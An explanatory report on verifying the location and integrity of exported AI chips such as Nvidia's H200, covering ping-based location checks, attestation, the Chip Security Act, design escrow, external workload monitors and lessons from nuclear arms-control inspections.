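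Attestation is in effect an electronic certificate of origin, and it doesn't rule out hidden functions either. A matching fingerprint shows that the firmware came from Nvidia, but Nvidia's own software can do things the company didn't intend, as when one of its drivers accidentally lifted the mining limit on the RTX 3060. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the circuits, so a trojan in the silicon would leave it unchanged.

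An owner of dummy servers could also try to cheat by connecting them to the internet, passing the auditor's random number to the real servers in China, and sending back the signed reports. Every step in the list would succeed, and the only sign of the fraud would be a short delay.

### Timing the reply

Ping-based location verification measures that delay. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds,

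distance ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 kilometres.

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

The chip's owner can make a nearby chip appear distant by delaying its reply, but can't make a distant chip appear close. The reply can't travel faster than light, and nobody can prepare it in advance because the random number is new each time.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit suggests, because cables don't run in straight lines, routers briefly delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, it adds 500 kilometres to the limit. The server can subtract the signing time if it is constant and known, but if it subtracts too much, it could accept a reply from a chip outside the permitted area.

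The formula also assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio signals are faster, covering nearly 300 kilometres in a millisecond, which is why some financial trading firms use microwave links. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply from 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres.

How useful this is depends on geography. Suppose a licence places a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in nearby Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so even a radio signal would need about 13 milliseconds for the round trip. A reply within 8 milliseconds therefore rules out China, and a chip in Johor should easily meet that limit.

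A location in Hanoi is much harder to verify because the Chinese border is only about 140 kilometres away. To rule out a site just across it, the reply would have to arrive within about 0.9 milliseconds, and signing may well take longer than that. Ping-based checks are therefore good for showing that a chip is in the right region, but they may not show which side of a border it is on.

Because networks are sometimes slow, the server can send many requests and keep the fastest reply. If 30 per cent of replies are late at random, the chance that ten in a row are late is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. A lasting problem, such as a detour in the network route, could still delay all ten.

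An auditor could also use timing to detect the dummy servers. If the auditor connected a laptop directly to a server in the warehouse, the reply should have almost no travel time. If the real servers were 2,000 kilometres away, each reply would take at least 13 milliseconds longer.

The simplest way for a smuggler to avoid a remote check is to keep the chip offline. But a chip in a crate won't reply either, nor will one in a data centre that blocks outside connections for security. So a missing reply is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling by itself.

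### Inspections, video and pings

In their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five groups of methods for locating exported chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based verification.

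The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find and at what cost. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification did.

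A simple example shows why pings could have such an advantage. Suppose exporters have shipped 1 million chips and smugglers have diverted 5,000 of them, or one in 200. None of the diverted chips reply, and 2 per cent of the others also fail to reply, for innocent reasons. About 25,000 chips are then silent, and one in five of those has been diverted. An inspector who visits only the silent chips would therefore find about 40 times as many diverted chips per chip examined as one who picks chips at random.

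The CSET result is unlikely to depend on one particular cost estimate, because it draws on ten million scenarios. But the scenarios all come from the same model, so any mistake in its structure affects all of them. The comparison also measures chips found per dollar, not whether pings alone would find enough chips.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping-based verification has "serious limitations" and that inspections remain a useful supplement, especially for following up on leads. CSET expects location checks to help by generating those leads and by forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

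Avellar (2026) reaches similar conclusions about location in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The report covers methods that could be in place within about a year. It also considers how to check who is using the chips and what for.

| Method | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Effective check of high-risk exports | Expensive and labour-intensive |
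| Video inspection or guided video tour | Cheaper than a visit | Easier to stage or fake, for example with AI-generated video |
| Timed replies from the chip | Location in near real time, at fairly low cost | Little information during shipping and storage |
| Deeper checks of the customer's ownership | Can find hidden owners before a sale | No monitoring after the sale |

The two studies differ mainly over video. Avellar includes it as a cheaper option with known risks, while CSET found that it did not meet the security criterion. The Super Micro case supports CSET's caution, because a warehouse full of labelled dummies could look just as convincing on camera, even without AI-generated footage.

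Avellar suggests using timed replies to detect anomalies, then following up with a video or on-site inspection. This would not help much with chips in storage, such as the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong, because they can't reply until someone installs them.

To verify end use, Avellar proposes comparing the customer's declared use with public information about its business. This comparison might have raised questions about a company like New Matrix, which had an empty office. It can show whether a declared use is plausible, but not what the chips are running.

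Avellar says BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor accredited by BIS could carry out the checks, but no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Avellar says would not fully solve its shortage of resources.

### Extracted keys and false reports

Attestation and ping-based verification share two assumptions: the secret key stays inside the chip, and the firmware answers truthfully.

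If someone copied the keys of 10,000 chips in China onto one small computer in Singapore, that computer could answer location checks for all of them. The replies would have valid signatures and arrive within a millisecond or two. This would be worse than having no check, because officials would have a detailed but false record that the chips were in Singapore. The risk is real because researchers have published physical attacks that defeat attestation on widely used commercial processors.

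The danger an attack poses to export controls depends largely on how much time it takes and how much damage it does per chip. A method that destroys the chip is useless to a smuggler who wants to run it, and one that takes a specialist a week per chip would be slow for a shipment of 10,000. A firmware flaw could affect every chip of the same model at once, as could a theft from the manufacturer if the manufacturer had kept copies of the keys.

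A hidden function could have the same effect while the key stays in place. For example, an undocumented command might make a chip sign a report containing the fingerprint of approved firmware while the chip runs different firmware. The verifier would receive a valid signature on a false report. The chip would also pass the timing test, because that test checks only where the key is.

An importing state worries that the chip's reply might contain more than its location. Engineers can record the reply and confirm that it has the expected length and format. But many methods of signing the reply use a random number that the chip generates, and a chip designed to leak information could generate that number so that the signature carries a short hidden message. Someone without the right secret could not tell this signature from an ordinary one.

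Even a truthful response to a ping doesn't identify the chip's user. An H200 in Johor can respond promptly while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. The November rule on remote access addresses this through customer checks, which pings don't make any easier.

### Nvidia's location software

Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated ping-based verification on Nvidia's H100s. The H200 is from the same generation and has much the same security features, so it should not need new silicon to support this method.

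In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres, apparently the tool Huang later called Fleet Intelligence. It reports data such as power use, temperature and errors, and it can estimate a chip's location, partly from how long messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said the software only reads information and can't control the chips. Customers choose whether to install it.

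An honest data centre has a good reason to use the software, because it helps find faulty machines. Because it is optional, the software can help a company show where its chips are, but it puts little pressure on smugglers or anyone else with something to hide, who have good reason not to use it. That would change if Nvidia or a government made regular replies a condition of sale.

### The Chip Security Act

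The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the bill includes the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The House had yet to vote as of 9 December, so the Act was not law.

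The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, sets out a detailed version of the Act, though negotiators may have changed its terms since. The June text requires the Commerce Secretary to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted to China or another destination of concern.

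The following would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by an American-headquartered company or its subsidiary, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

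The text calls the company statements "attestations", but they are unrelated to the signed reports described above. To qualify, an American company must show that it keeps continuous, secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud provider could therefore comply at its own data centre in Malaysia without any tracking function in the chips.

The Secretary can require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The final rule may also require companies, after a reasonable time for repairs, to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The Secretary may keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Gaming chips, ordinary central processors and network switches are exempt.

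If the president signed the June version on 31 December 2026, its deadlines would be:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Late July 2027 | Report to Congress on the planned mechanisms |
| Late September 2027 | Proposed regulations |
| End of 2027 | Final rule and requirement for exported chips |
| End of 2028 | First assessment of stronger mechanisms |
| Up to two years after that assessment | Possible requirement for stronger mechanisms |

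Earlier versions of the bill had stricter requirements and a shorter deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up redraft, extended the main deadline from 180 days to a year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", but still required mechanisms to implement location verification. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". In June this became "to the extent consistent with" the Secretary's recommendations, which gives the department considerable control over how strict the requirement is.

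The June text says that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware. (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) But the text doesn't forbid these mechanisms, and it leaves the Secretary's other export control powers intact. The clause suggests that its drafters did not want kill switches, but a Chinese buyer couldn't treat it as a promise that chips won't have them.

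The June text also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, although Nanos and colleagues see re-exports from there as the largest source of smuggled chips. A company like Hao Global could buy chips in Texas that had no location mechanism and then export them illegally. Manufacturers might put the same firmware into every chip anyway, but nobody would have to run the checks before export.

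### The arguments over the bill

Supporters argue that BIS can't keep up with smuggling by hand. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months, and says BIS needs technology that lets companies report possible diversion. The Inspector General's audit, which described analysts working with spreadsheets, gives this argument some support. The Super Micro scheme allegedly used tools as simple as a hair dryer, so even a check that a skilled attacker could defeat would have made it harder to carry out.

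The Semiconductor Industry Association objects that the mandates might be infeasible, but Representative Foster says people at Nvidia privately called them feasible. Newsroom America credits this story to *MIT Technology Review*. It is one cosponsor's account of a private conversation, but the demonstrations on H100s and Nvidia's own software make it credible.

The association could still have a point. It represents many companies besides Nvidia, and their products may lack a suitable key or the firmware to use it. Some customers run data centres with no outside connection. Making a method work on a cooperative customer's H100s is also much easier than making it work on every covered product while the owner tries to defeat it. The June text allows for some of this by letting the Secretary choose among mechanisms. The Secretary can also waive the requirements, but only after finding that they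 would unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that existing powers can't deal with foreign competitors' chips.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location verification could make American chips less secure and compromise the systems they power, including those of allied countries. This concern is reasonable because a landmark server needs a route to the chip, and a mistake in the software that handles its requests could give an attacker the same route. The record of every chip's location and user would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service or a thief.

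The risk the mechanism adds depends on its design. A check that uses the H200's existing signing function and sends only a random number and a signature would add little. Software that collects data about the whole server and installs its own updates would add much more. Under the June text, the Secretary must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when designing the later, stronger mechanisms.

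Nvidia's best argument is about consent, which it used in its H20 blog post to distinguish monitoring from kill switches. Foreign buyers can choose other suppliers, and a legal duty to report a chip's location to Washington gives them a reason to do so. A location check can't switch a chip off, so it is much less threatening than a kill switch. But a buyer who suspects hidden functions may doubt that the chip contains only a location check.

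Other critics think the bill requires too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections are "periodic" and need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports the objection. Rehman also wants the Commerce Department to act well before the deadlines. A company that began buying H200s for China in 2026 could have finished buying them by the end of 2027.

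### Operating licences and off-switches

A chip keeps working whatever the result of ping-based verification. Under the operating licences CNAS proposed, it would stop unless it regularly received permission to continue. The roles are the reverse of those in attestation, as the chip sends a random number to the regulator or manufacturer, which signs a message allowing the chip to run until a certain date. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored in its hardware and starts a countdown.

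If licences lasted 30 days, a diverted chip would stop within 30 days, even if the smuggler kept it offline, unless someone fooled the licensing system or disabled the check. But chips in a legitimate data centre would also stop if a network failure or a political dispute prevented renewal for that long. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to smugglers.

An undeclared circuit of this kind is a backdoor, whatever the reason for including it. If the manufacturer publishes the design and lets the buyer's engineers inspect the finished chip, the same circuit can serve as a safeguard. The buyer would still depend on a foreign regulator to renew the licence every month.

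## Which checks a licence would need

Suppose an exporter applies for a licence to send 10,000 H200s to one data centre in China. At about $23,000 per chip, the price that Hsu's order from Lenovo implies, the shipment is worth about $230 million. Before relying on the licence, the exporting or importing government would want evidence for six claims.

| Claim | Strongest practical check | Who performs it | Access needed | Destroys samples? | Remaining doubt | Status |
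|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made where stated | Open a few chips and compare the dies with factory records | Independent teardown laboratory | Sample chips, production records | Yes | Chips outside the sample; a hidden customer | Current rules rely on company statements; teardowns are routine but not required |
| Below the performance limit | Run benchmarks, then count the processing units on a photographed die | US testing laboratory | Sample chips | One or two | A later increase in clock speed | Sample testing is in current rules; the count is not |
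| Switched-off capacity not restorable | Trace each limit to a fuse or setting and try to undo it | Engineers independent of the maker | Design files, firmware source, debug keys | Possibly | An undiscovered flaw; a later update | Proposal |
| No undeclared control or communication function | Review the design, prove properties of the security circuits, compare samples with the layout | Reviewers both governments accept | Complete design, firmware source, sample chips | Yes | Anything the proofs and images leave out | Demonstrated only on simpler chips |
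| Each unit identifiable | Have every chip sign a new random number | Exporter, then inspectors on site | Data connection, list of public keys | No | Copied keys | Works on current chips; not in current rules |
| Each unit still at the approved site | Time the signed replies and visit silent chips | BIS or an accredited auditor | Nearby server, network link, right of entry | No | Nearby borders, stored chips, remote users | Visits are in current rules; timing works on H100s, and a bill in Congress would allow it as proof |

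The owner of the data centre can give inspectors nearly everything they need to identify and locate the chips. Checks for restorable capacity and undeclared functions need Nvidia's help, and no current rule requires Nvidia to provide it.

At little cost, the exporter could give BIS the public keys of all 10,000 chips before shipment, and the testing laboratory could record which chips it sampled. Inspectors in China could then confirm that the chips in the racks are the ones that left the United States. The H200 rule requires neither step.

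The performance test also needs a published method. The Bureau of Industry and Security can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, so laboratories have an incentive to be careful. But careless testing is hard to define without a common standard.

### Design escrow and witnessed fabrication

Under design escrow, Nvidia would deposit its files with a custodian, who would let approved reviewers study them under supervision. The deposit would include the design code, the layout file, the fuse settings and the firmware source. The custodian would record a digital fingerprint of each file to expose later changes.

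Reviewers would have a lot to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers the case in which inspectors don't trust the chip's designer. They then have to show that the finished chip matches the layout, that the layout matches the design code, and that the design has no backdoor. They could compare layout and code by running the design software again, but modern design jobs can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single chip, and two runs may produce different layouts. Alternatively, they could work backwards from the layout to the circuit, as specialist companies already do in patent disputes.

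The obvious objection to disclosing Nvidia's designs is that they are among the most valuable trade secrets in the world. Baker and colleagues reply that disclosure may do less harm than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. That argument is unlikely to persuade Nvidia to disclose the rest. Nvidia also couldn't simply show the files to Chinese engineers, because sharing the design of a controlled chip is itself a controlled export. It would be more realistic to have reviewers from a third country inspect the files and report their findings to both governments without sharing the files themselves.

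The British centre that examined Huawei's source code offers a model for such a review. Its oversight board included the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and had a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair, so the company could see how the inspectors treated its secrets (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021). Huawei accepted the arrangement to keep selling in Britain, and Nvidia has a similar reason to consider one while Beijing restricts H200 imports.

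Escrow covers only the design. With witnessed fabrication, inspectors would also watch the foundry make the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspection of chip factories as highly feasible within a year, using human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits.

A witness at the factory couldn't see the transistors, but could confirm that the file used for the masks has the same fingerprint as the file in escrow, keep the masks under seal between production runs, and follow the wafers to the packaging company. The witness could also choose the samples for delayering, so that the foundry couldn't prepare special ones. It is too late for any of this with existing H200s, so inspectors would have to rely on delayering alone.

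Witnessing and escrow depend on each other. Without escrow, a witness can confirm only that the foundry accurately copied a file that no outsider has read. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available techniques for design and fabrication, found that none gives enough protection by itself, and recommended several layers of defence.

### Firmware and open security circuits

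Nvidia already signs its firmware, which shows where it came from. If Nvidia also published the source code and build instructions, outsiders could compile the code and check that its fingerprint matches the one the chip reports. They would then know that the code they had read was the code on the chip, something the British inspectors of Huawei's equipment could not show.

The chip's start-up code takes the fingerprint. Baker and colleagues point out that this firmware is in effect checking itself, so a malicious version could report a false result. They suggest delayering and scanning the memory that holds the first piece of start-up code. That memory is a small part of the chip, so the work is much more manageable than photographing a whole die.

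Firmware updates are a second difficulty. A licence could list the approved versions and treat any other as a breach, but urgent security fixes would then have to wait for review. The exporting state might also want to force updates that the importing state wants to refuse. Chips could be designed to accept an update only if both Nvidia and a body that the importing state trusts had signed it. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a related division of labour for an arms-control measuring device, in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it.

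A more thorough remedy is to publish the security circuit's design so that anyone can look for flaws in it. OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners launched in 2019, does this for a small security processor that checks firmware at start-up and protects secret keys. Such a circuit is also small enough to examine thoroughly. At the rate estimated earlier for an H200, a microscope would need about six days to photograph the lowest layer of one square millimetre.

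Baker and colleagues warn that a chip could contain a perfect copy of the open security circuit as a decoy, while another, undocumented circuit makes the real decisions. Inspectors would therefore have to trace the open circuit's connections to the rest of the chip. They also note that Nvidia's processors use a broader-purpose system processor instead of a separate security module. An open security circuit would have to wait for a new chip design, so it would not help with the 10,000 H200s in this licence.

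### Monitors outside the chip

Inspectors can avoid some of these problems by measuring the chip with external equipment that doesn't rely on the chip's own reports. This is especially useful if the licence limits what the buyer may do, for example by allowing them to run finished AI models on the chips but not to train new ones.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detection software learned only from permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false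 alarm in 8.8 hours.

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The per-chip rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm, but inspectors couldn't follow up every alarm. They could instead look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, since a large training run uses many chips together.

The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work on the buyer's own chips. Kimpson showed that slipping 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold could completely hide one kind of forbidden training. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so nothing would have alerted the inspector. The tests used a small AI model, and the operator did not adapt the disguises to the detector.

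An inspector could also use network traffic as evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway sends the inspector a fingerprint of all the traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. The inspector can later demand selected pieces for examination in a secure facility and check that they match their fingerprints.

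Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The operator uses an optical splitter, a passive component that diverts part of the light in a fibre, to monitor everything sent to the inspector. If a field in a network message could carry a hidden signal, the gateway overwrites it with random numbers that both sides generate together. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The proposal relies on guards or cameras to prevent anyone from adding another connection.

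An importing state could use the same gateway to block unknown remote commands. But the design doesn't clean up users' requests, because they can contain almost any text or data. A 64-bit trigger is only as long as eight letters, so it could arrive inside an ordinary chatbot request.

The monitors could have hidden functions too. Baker and colleagues warn that an inspector could use a network tap or sensor for espionage or sabotage. Their suggested precautions include dismantling randomly chosen devices and using simple, open designs that both sides have checked.

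### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They may want to confirm that a sealed container holds part of a warhead, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal how the warhead works. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements but shows only a green or red light. The host country fears that the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that it will show green whatever is in the container.

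Testing a chip is not enough to rule out hidden functions. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warned that performance tests would not detect "hidden switches", which make equipment behave correctly in tests and give false results in use. A chip that slows down for a benchmark would defeat testing in the same way.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, summed up the difficulty in the question "Who gets it last?" Whoever has the device last could alter it, and the two sides can't both be last. They proposed this procedure:

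1. Both sides design the device together and keep identical copies of the design.
2. The host examines and approves several finished devices.
3. The inspectors randomly choose one device to use and at least one to take home. Both sides seal the remaining devices as spares.
4. The inspectors compare the device they took home with the design, dismantling it if necessary.
5. Both sides test the device chosen for use and then take the measurement.

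The host can't know which of the ten devices the inspectors will take home and open. If it alters all ten, they will find an altered one. If it alters five, the chance that they use an altered device and take home a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent. If they take home four devices instead of one, the host's best chance falls to about 11 per cent. Both figures assume that the inspectors recognise an alteration when they see it.

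*Random selection as a confidence building tool*, a presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory, cautions that the method works only if inspectors keep track of both devices throughout, because a swap after the draw would defeat it. Tolk adds that inspectors have to choose before the device measures anything secret. Similarly, they would have to choose an H200 before it processed a Chinese company's data, because afterwards its owner would be reluctant to send it to an American laboratory.

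Britain and Norway tested these ideas together from 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an exercise in which Norway played a nuclear-armed country dismantling a bomb while British inspectors observed. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. An information barrier that the two countries had designed together confirmed the material all four times the inspectors used it. The inspectors finished with high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the dismantling process.

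The exercise also exposed weaknesses. Nobody checked the host's equipment for tampering, although the participants recognised that this would be vital in a real inspection. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts and could have taken unsupervised measurements.

The problem most relevant to AI chips is that the inspectors could not confirm that the object was the declared weapon. They requested documents about its provenance, but Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that such papers have "limited value" without measurements and other supporting evidence. A chip's certificate of origin has the same limitation.

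Norway and the United Kingdom went on to test the device with real plutonium and wrote its software in two different ways to see which would be easier to check. Their 2015 report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, says both sides must be satisfied that equipment performs its expected tasks "and nothing else", but still describes the device as a research tool. By then, the two friendly countries had spent eight years on a battery-powered box built largely from standard electronic parts. An H200 is far more complicated, and the United States and China trust each other much less.

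Inspection procedures can cause friction even between allies. In an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, this happened partly because the inspectors had not expected to have to justify some of their checks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. A chip licence should therefore state in advance which chips inspectors may open, which tests they may run and who may watch.

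### Where the analogy fails

Random selection is good at finding differences between devices, but a hidden function in the H200's master design would be in every copy. Arms-control inspectors would recognise an unexpected circuit in a device because they helped to design it. Nvidia designed the H200 alone, so a Chinese laboratory without the design files would have nothing to compare the chip's circuits with.

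MacArthur and colleagues also want equipment to be simple and modular, with no secret keys and no "black boxes" from either side. An H200 is complex and confidential, and it relies on a secret key.

Tolk's advice to buy equipment anonymously is more useful. An importing state could compare its licensed H200s with ones bought anonymously in other countries. Licensed chips have to pass through the United States for testing, and an intelligence agency could alter them there. The comparison could reveal a change made only to the licensed chips, and it wouldn't require Nvidia's help.

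Joint design and random selection are much better suited to monitors outside the chip than to the chip itself. Two governments could agree on the design of a current probe or network tap, and both devices are cheap enough to take randomly selected units apart. If both governments trust the monitors, they can check some of the buyer's activity without trusting the chip. The monitors still can't show that the chip has no off-switch.

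### Matching checks to harm

A sceptic could reasonably object that a full inspection costs more than it protects. By the earlier estimate, photographing the lowest layer of one H200 die would cost $24 million, about a tenth of the value of the 10,000 chips. Photographing the wiring as well might cost $240 million, more than the whole shipment is worth. The exporting state would be spending most of its money on licensed chips, which it already knows the most about, while smugglers may already have brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China without any inspection.

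The cost per chip falls if one examination can serve many licences. Spread over a million H200s, $240 million comes to $240 per chip, or about 1 per cent of the price. The foundry would have to keep using the same masks, and inspectors would still need to make quicker comparisons between batches.

Even then, not every claim deserves the same effort. A check is worth paying for if

cost of the check < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm.

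Suppose a $24 million examination would reduce the probability of a hidden off-switch in the H200 from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It would be worth the money only if a shutdown would do more than $4.8 billion of damage ($24 million ÷ 0.005). Shutting down one data centre with $230 million worth of chips is unlikely to do that much damage. But every H200 in the country would have the same off-switch, and someone might use them all at once. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An importing state should therefore consider all the chips of one design together, because assessing each licence separately would make the examination look like a waste of money.

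The probabilities in this example are guesses, and nobody has good data to replace them. The comparison still helps decide which checks can be cheap.

An exporting state could skip the check for restorable capacity on the H200, because the chip would stay below the licensing ceiling even with all of its units switched on. For the H20, officials would have good reason to demand proof that nobody could remove its speed restriction, since doing so might roughly quadruple the chip's TPP. Diversion is a proven problem for both chips, and checks of identity and location are fairly cheap.

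An importing state can match its checks to how the chips will be used. A shutdown would be a nuisance for a video recommendation service but could be dangerous in a power grid or a military command system. For ordinary uses, the government might accept network isolation and a comparison with chips from other countries. For critical systems, it could exclude foreign chips or use several suppliers so that one off-switch couldn't shut down the whole system.

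The US government is already developing graded checks for custom chips. Rambus, which sells chip security technology, reports that in August 2026 the National Security Agency published a catalogue of threats to custom chips during design and manufacture. The agency also published the first of three planned guides, each for a different level of assurance.

One risk of grading is that a dangerous debug command might look harmless and receive only a light check. Reviewers should therefore judge a function by everything it can reach, not just its apparent purpose.

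Governments would also need to know how good their inspectors are. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online forum discussion, considers mixing altered chips into the samples to see whether inspectors flag them. Making altered H200s would require expensive new masks, so it would be cheaper to change the layout file that the inspectors use for comparison, as the red team did in the experiment by Puschner and colleagues.

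The value of a check also depends on which exports it makes possible. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that better verification could let countries export AI chips more widely while keeping detailed safeguards. If a check persuaded both governments to allow a $230 million sale they would otherwise have blocked, Nvidia and its customer might be willing to pay several million dollars for it. O'Gara and colleagues see the same potential benefit, but caution that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing controls.
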